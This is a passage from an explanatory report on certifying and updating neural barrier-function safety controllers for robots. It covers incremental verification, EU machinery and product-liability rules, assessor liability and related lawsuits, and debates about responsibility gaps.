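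A plan for the braking robot could allow updates to the network's weights as long as its structure, its inputs and the claim stay the same. For each update, two independent verifiers would have to prove the barrier condition, and the robot's computer would have to reproduce the verified network's outputs. Adding a sensor or using the robot outdoors would require a new assessment.

Advance approval suits a barrier function with a full proof, because the verifier rechecks every state after each update. It is less suitable for a function tested on samples, because the assessor has to provide new test states for every update.

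The plan's limits also have to be relative to the original claim, not the previous version. If each update is allowed to lengthen the stopping distance by 2%, ten updates can lengthen it by 22%.

The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent procedure. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning, under which changes that the provider sets out at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. But the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and this rule is not among those that the European Union required the Commission in July 2026 to carry over to the machinery rules. The closest equivalent for machinery is full quality assurance, under which a notified body approves the manufacturer's procedures for design and testing. A notified body might also accept that an update within a range already proved safe can't affect compliance.

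### Proving an updated network faster

When a network is updated, a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes IVAN, a program that records how the verifier split up the problem for the old network. Starting from the most useful of these splits made checking the updated network 2.4 times faster on average and up to 43 times faster. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the average was 3.8 times. At 2.4 times the speed, the 36-minute proof by Vertovec and colleagues would take 15 minutes. This helps a manufacturer that retrains often, but for a small robot, a day of braking tests will probably still take more time than the proof.

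*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that reuses results when the network stays the same and the question becomes narrower. It records which combinations of active and inactive neurons cannot produce a violation. Those combinations still cannot produce one over a smaller range of states, so the verifier can skip them. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

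If a proof for speeds up to 4 m/s runs out of time, the engineers could reuse the recorded combinations when they try again with a limit of 3.4 m/s. If the first proof had succeeded, it would already cover the lower speeds. But the 40 kg arm changes the equations of motion, so the old results may no longer hold.

### Barriers that keep learning

Another approach is to verify a range of networks at once. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) gives the verifier an interval for each weight instead of a single number. If the proof succeeds, every network whose weights stay within those intervals is safe to use without a new proof. Wider intervals permit larger updates, but they also loosen the verifier's bounds, so the proof may fail.

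For example, suppose the balancing machine with the weak motor has the barrier function $h = c - x^2$, where $x$ is the lean and training may adjust only $c$. The function is valid for every positive $c$ up to 0.81, so the machine can learn any value in this range without another proof. If training produces 0.9, the software uses 0.81 instead.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region of weights they can certify in a large network, then move any update that falls outside it back in. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method. In their tests, the method matched or beat existing ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers that keep learning by trial and error. Its fast method of calculating bounds becomes less precise as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region in which the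 controller can learn. For a barrier function, the verifier would also have to bound the gradient for every permitted set of weights.

Even if every permitted function is valid, switching between them can be unsafe. Suppose the balancing machine leans at 0.88 when an update reduces $c$ from 0.81 to 0.64. The old function's protected region includes leans up to 0.9, but the new one's includes them only up to 0.8. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the filter now finds no command that satisfies the barrier condition. The software should therefore install an update only when the robot is inside the new protected region, for example while it is parked.

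A drone in changing wind can't always wait to be recertified. In the *Neural Barriers* experiments, using a larger amount of recent flight data made the adapting controller safer, as measured by $h$, which is negative when the drone is outside the protected region. With 500 data points, $h$ was negative 1.43% of the time and fell as low as −0.23. With 2,400, it was negative 0.38% of the time and fell only to −0.01. This is a large improvement, but an assessor could not treat it as proof that the drone always stays in the protected region.

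Sometimes a robot's surroundings change but the way it moves does not, as when a warehouse puts a new rack in an aisle. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the old barrier function and controller where nothing has changed and adjusts them only around the new unsafe region. The method is meant to work while the system is running, without retraining from scratch. For a robot near people, the manufacturer would still need approval for the repair method, since no assessor could examine each repair before the robot used it.

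In the EU, a robot may not change its own safety settings if this could create a hazard. Proving that the barrier function is valid for a range of weights could help a manufacturer show that no permitted update would create one, provided that the robot also switches safely between weights.

### What to log and report

The Machinery Regulation requires the robot to log software versions and safety decisions, and also to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, authorised or not. If someone raises the assumed braking deceleration from 1.5 to 2 m/s², the robot should have a record of the change. The planned standard EN 50742 reached its final draft in 2026, according to IBF Solutions. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists logging and evidence collection among the standard's subjects.

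These records don't show whether the floor is slippery or the brakes are worn. The site operator should keep a separate log:

| What to record | When | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration in a hard stop with the heaviest load | Start of each shift | Before it falls to the value in the proof |
| Payload, tool and software version | At every change | If the instructions don't permit the combination |
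| Floor surface, layout and number of robots | At every change | If a value is outside the claim |
| Negative $h$, or no permitted command | Continuously | After any occurrence |
| Near misses and contact with people | When they happen | At once |

Regular measurements let the operator act before the proof stops applying. Suppose the proof assumes a braking deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s². If the measured value falls from 1.9 in January to 1.7 in June, then at that rate it will reach 1.5 in November, so the operator should replace the brakes well before then.

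The operator also needs to tell the manufacturer, because other sites may have the same problem. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots don't comply must correct, withdraw or recall them, and it must inform the national authorities immediately if people are at risk. Importers and distributors have similar duties. The Machinery Regulation doesn't impose these duties on a warehouse company that only uses the robot, although workplace safety law may require it to report accidents. The purchase contract should therefore require the operator to report near misses and unexpected brake wear.

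The European Union's July 2026 changes will make the rules for manufacturers stricter. By August 2028, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery must reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Manufacturers of high-risk systems will then need regular data from the sites where their robots work.

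## Who answers when a certified barrier fails

Suppose the braking robot hits a warehouse worker and breaks her leg. It had no scanner, and a notified body had certified its learned barrier function. A software company trained the function, a manufacturer built it into the robot, an integrator installed the robot, and the warehouse company employs the worker. Who has to pay her depends on what caused the accident and which country's law applies, not on the certificate.

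### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries its defective products cause, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that a company first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026, so it would apply to a robot first sold there in February 2027.

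The directive counts software as a product, so the worker can claim against the software company as well as the robot's manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If a manufacturer installs a barrier function that university researchers published for free, the manufacturer, not the researchers, is liable for its faults.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it keeps learning after sale. If its purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider whether it failed to do so. That would apply to a safety filter sold on its own, since its only purpose is to prevent collisions.

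A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Robots with the same network file share its errors, so a counterexample found after one accident could support claims about the whole fleet. The European Parliament and Council add that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If many warehouses have polished floors, a warning in the manual about floor grip may not protect the manufacturer.

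Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. The worker can claim for her injured leg, for medically recognised psychological harm, and for a broken phone if she also used it privately. The warehouse company can't claim under it for damaged racks or lost working time.

### What the worker has to prove

The worker must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. This would be very difficult if only the manufacturer had the network and the logs. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court must therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the written claim, the brake tests, the decision log and the verifier's output. The court can require the manufacturer to explain the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets, for example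 by restricting who sees the weights. National law still governs disclosure by third parties, so the worker may not be able to get the notified body's file.

The court must presume that the robot is defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

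The Machinery Regulation requires the one-year log of safety decisions only for self-evolving systems, and a missing log can count as breaking a safety requirement. The dispute over whether frozen networks count as self-evolving could therefore affect what the worker has to prove.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove her case, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

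The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example by using the proof and the log to show that the barrier condition held throughout the robot's approach. But this may only show that the brakes were at fault, and the manufacturer is liable for those too. The proof is more useful to the software company, which didn't make the brakes.

### The manufacturer's defences

Certification does not protect a manufacturer from liability. A manufacturer has a defence if it can show that a legal requirement caused the defect, but no law requires a barrier function to assume 2 m/s² of braking.

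Manufacturers can also usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. This defence isn't available if the manufacturer still controls the defective software or failed to supply an update needed for safety. Under the directive, the manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

A manufacturer's most important defence when a learned barrier function is defective is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts have to judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew. The defence is weak for a simple wheeled robot, because a freely available verifier might find a counterexample in minutes.

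The manufacturer of a humanoid has a better argument, since no general verifier can handle as many variables as a humanoid has. The worker's lawyer could reply that a longer search might have found the failure, and that engineers already knew networks can fail between samples. The outcome may depend on whether the defect is the state where the barrier condition failed or the decision to rely on a network that nobody could check.

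Knowledge gained after the sale can also count if the manufacturer still controls the software. Suppose researchers publish a verifier in 2031 that can check the humanoid's network, and the humanoid injures someone in 2032. A manufacturer that was still supplying updates would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The worker has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot was first sold or used, unless she has sued by then.

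### Five causes of the same accident

| Cause | Who could be liable to the worker | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model assumes 2 m/s² of braking, but the robot manages 1.5 m/s² on floors it was designed for | Manufacturer, perhaps the software company | Who supplied the figure of 2 m/s² |
| The verifier missed a state where the barrier condition fails | Manufacturer and software company | Whether the robot reached that state |
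| The site polished its floor until it was too slippery | Manufacturer or employer | Whether the manufacturer should have expected this |
| An integrator added 40 kg and told nobody | Integrator or manufacturer | Whether this was a substantial modification |
| The assessor overlooked a gap in the proof | Manufacturer, perhaps the assessor | Whether a careful assessor would have noticed |

If the manufacturer told the software company to assume 2 m/s², the software company has a defence because it was following instructions. If the software company chose the figure itself, both may be liable. The worker can then claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. But a small software company can make the manufacturer agree in advance not to recover a share from it. A manufacturer that buys its barrier function from a start-up may therefore have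 to bear the whole cost, though contracts cannot reduce what the worker receives.

A verifier's developer is unlikely to be liable for its errors. The verifier isn't installed in the robot, so it isn't a component, and many verifiers are free research software. The manufacturer remains liable for a defective robot, whichever verifier it used.

The warehouse company's mistake with the floor doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the robot was also defective. Whether the worker can sue her employer depends on national law. In Germany, she generally can only if the employer acted intentionally. Statutory accident insurance compensates her, and the insurer may then take over her claim against the manufacturer.

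The worker could be worst off after the integrator's change. An integrator that makes a substantial modification to a robot and puts it back into use is liable as its manufacturer. But if the 40 kg arm does not count as a substantial modification, the integrator would not be liable under the directive, and the original manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when sold. The worker would then have to prove under national law that the integrator was careless, without the directive's presumptions. She could still argue that the robot was defective from the start if customers commonly add arms and the manufacturer did nothing to prepare for it.

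The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules.

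### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken initial steps. The survey found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

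Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A worker injured in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive where possible.

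The national laws will also differ. Finland intends to keep excluding the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, so a humanoid's manufacturer could win in Germany and lose in Finland after identical accidents. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording to define when a case is too difficult for the claimant. The directive doesn't expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

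### Suing in the United States

In the United States, the worker usually couldn't sue the warehouse company. Under state workers' compensation laws, injured employees are entitled to medical costs and part of their lost wages without having to prove fault, but they give up the right to sue their employer except in narrow cases such as intentional harm. Texas lets private employers opt out of this system.

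She can still sue the manufacturer, the software company and the integrator. Workers' compensation doesn't pay for pain and suffering, so her lawyers have a strong reason to blame the robot even if the floor was the main cause. In many states, a manufacturer that loses can't make the employer contribute to the damages.

Product liability is mostly state law. Courts distinguish between manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. An error in a trained network is probably a design defect, since every copy has it. In many states, the worker would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For the braking robot, she could point to a scanner or to the handwritten barrier function with a lower braking figure. An alternative is harder to find for a humanoid, because a scanner that cut its power might make it fall on her.

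Courts disagree about whether software alone is a product, which would matter mainly for a claim against the software company. US law has no general equivalent of the EU's presumption for technically complex cases, but US claimants can usually demand far more documents before trial than claimants in most European countries.

### When the assessor was careless

The EU directive doesn't list assessors among those liable, so a claim against a notified body depends on national law. The most important precedent concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits to its factory between 1998 and 2008. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands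 of women had received PIP implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 (case C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court held that whether a patient could claim damages for a breach of these duties depended on national law.

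Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2020, it ruled in another PIP case that a notified body can, in principle, be liable to patients. In France, an appeals court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. Important evidence in the French litigation showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making.

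For a learned barrier function, comparable evidence could be a verifier report with unfinished cells, or brake tests that fall below the value in the proof. A notified body that sees either and still issues a certificate would be in a weak position in court. The *Schmitt* ruling also gives assessors a bad incentive not to ask for the brake tests, because the results might oblige them to act. An assessor can protect itself better by checking the network's digital fingerprint on a few robots. A similar check, comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output, would have exposed the fraud.

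The ruling concerned medical devices, and courts may treat machinery differently. EU lawmakers have since required unannounced audits of many medical device manufacturers. Under the Machinery Regulation's full quality assurance procedure, notified bodies may make unannounced visits but don't have to.

US courts have allowed negligence claims against organisations that approve products. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal. A California appeals court held that the magazine's publisher could be liable for a careless endorsement, even though it had neither made nor sold the shoes. But the court refused to apply strict product liability, under which she wouldn't have had to prove carelessness. The decision let her case proceed but didn't settle whether the publisher had been careless.

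Hanberry said she had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes. A warehouse worker doesn't choose the robot and may never see its certificate, so *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967) may be more useful to her. In that case, a federal court refused to dismiss a claim that Underwriters Laboratories had negligently approved the design of a fire extinguisher that later exploded.

An assessor can limit its liability by certifying only what it checked. "The barrier condition holds for this network file if the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² or more" is much easier to defend than "the robot is safe". That certificate assumes the braking rate, so the warehouse company should ask who checked that the robot can achieve it.

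Making assessors liable for every accident would probably drive away the university groups that are best at checking proofs, since one serious injury could cost them far more than they earned from the assessment. Liability for negligence is more reasonable, particularly because an assessor would have little excuse for not rerunning a small proof, which takes only minutes.

### Lawsuits over real robots

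No court appears to have decided a case about a learned barrier function, but several recent lawsuits concern robots that work near people. The closest to the warehouse accident is a claim against Starship Technologies, which makes food delivery robots. A 73-year-old Arizona State University employee alleges that one of them injured her in 2023, according to *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026). According to the complaint, as described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), she was working as a parking attendant when the robot knocked her to the ground. Workers' compensation would not normally prevent this claim, because Starship was not her employer.

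In another case, a New Jersey man says a robot struck him while he was cycling, and he plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

In September 2025, the robotics technician Peter Hinterdobler sued both Tesla, which had employed him, and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million. He alleges that an industrial arm struck him without warning in 2023 while he was helping to take it apart, Manufacturing Dive reports. The workers' compensation rule may bar his claim against Tesla but should not bar the one against Fanuc. He does not blame a learned controller in the reported allegations.

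Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he had warned that the robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). Figure denies the claims and says it fired him for poor performance. Nobody in this case alleges an injury, but a written warning from a safety engineer could become important evidence if a robot later hurt someone.

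All four are allegations. The best example of a finding about a machine that relies on neural networks involves a car. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The jury held the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, which is not a finding of a defect, into reports that Tesla's more advanced driving software had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights.

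### Is there a responsibility gap?

Liability law can compensate the worker without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for what some learning machines do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns its behaviour, its maker and operator may both have too little control over a particular action to be responsible for it. Society then has to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

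A common reply is that people still decide whether to use the machine. Someone chose to sell the braking robot without a scanner, after a test that could not rule out failures at 0.1% of states. Although nobody chose the weights that made it fail at one particular state, that person can be responsible for taking the risk, even if they could not predict the accident. Matthias could answer that knowing something may go wrong is different from controlling what does. This is true, but we already blame people who take unreasonable risks with conventional machines.

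Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias's responsibility gap is four problems. People may be unable to identify who is at fault, to get an explanation, or to hold a public authority to account, and engineers may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm. A proof and a decision log could help explain the accident, but they wouldn't make the engineers recognise their duty to prevent another.

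The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, people will blame the human nearest to it, even if that person had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses to protect its passengers, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

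The nearest person is sometimes at fault. The Uber driver's job, for example, was to watch the road. But a court can blame the driver and still hold the manufacturer responsible for its share, as the Miami jury did.

The written claim for the braking robot names someone who can supply each assumption. If that person also had to keep the assumption true, the claim would close much of the gap. After an accident on a polished floor, nobody could say that floor grip was somebody else's job. The claim would help less with the verifier error, because it doesn't name anyone who vouches for the verifier. The manufacturer should name that person and, if the evidence came only from samples, whoever accepted the remaining risk. The claim also can't help with a change that the integrator conceals.

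Naming owners could even create the problem Elish describes. Suppose the warehouse company makes a shift supervisor responsible for floor grip but gives her no way to measure it and no authority to stop the robots. After the accident, the company would have a document that names her but not the manager who refused to pay for the brake tests.

The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models tries to prevent this. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, says providers must separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee, monitor and independently check it, and give them all enough staff, money and information. The code doesn't apply to warehouse robots, but the same rule would help the supervisor. She should be named in the claim only if she can test the floor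 and stop the robots when it fails.
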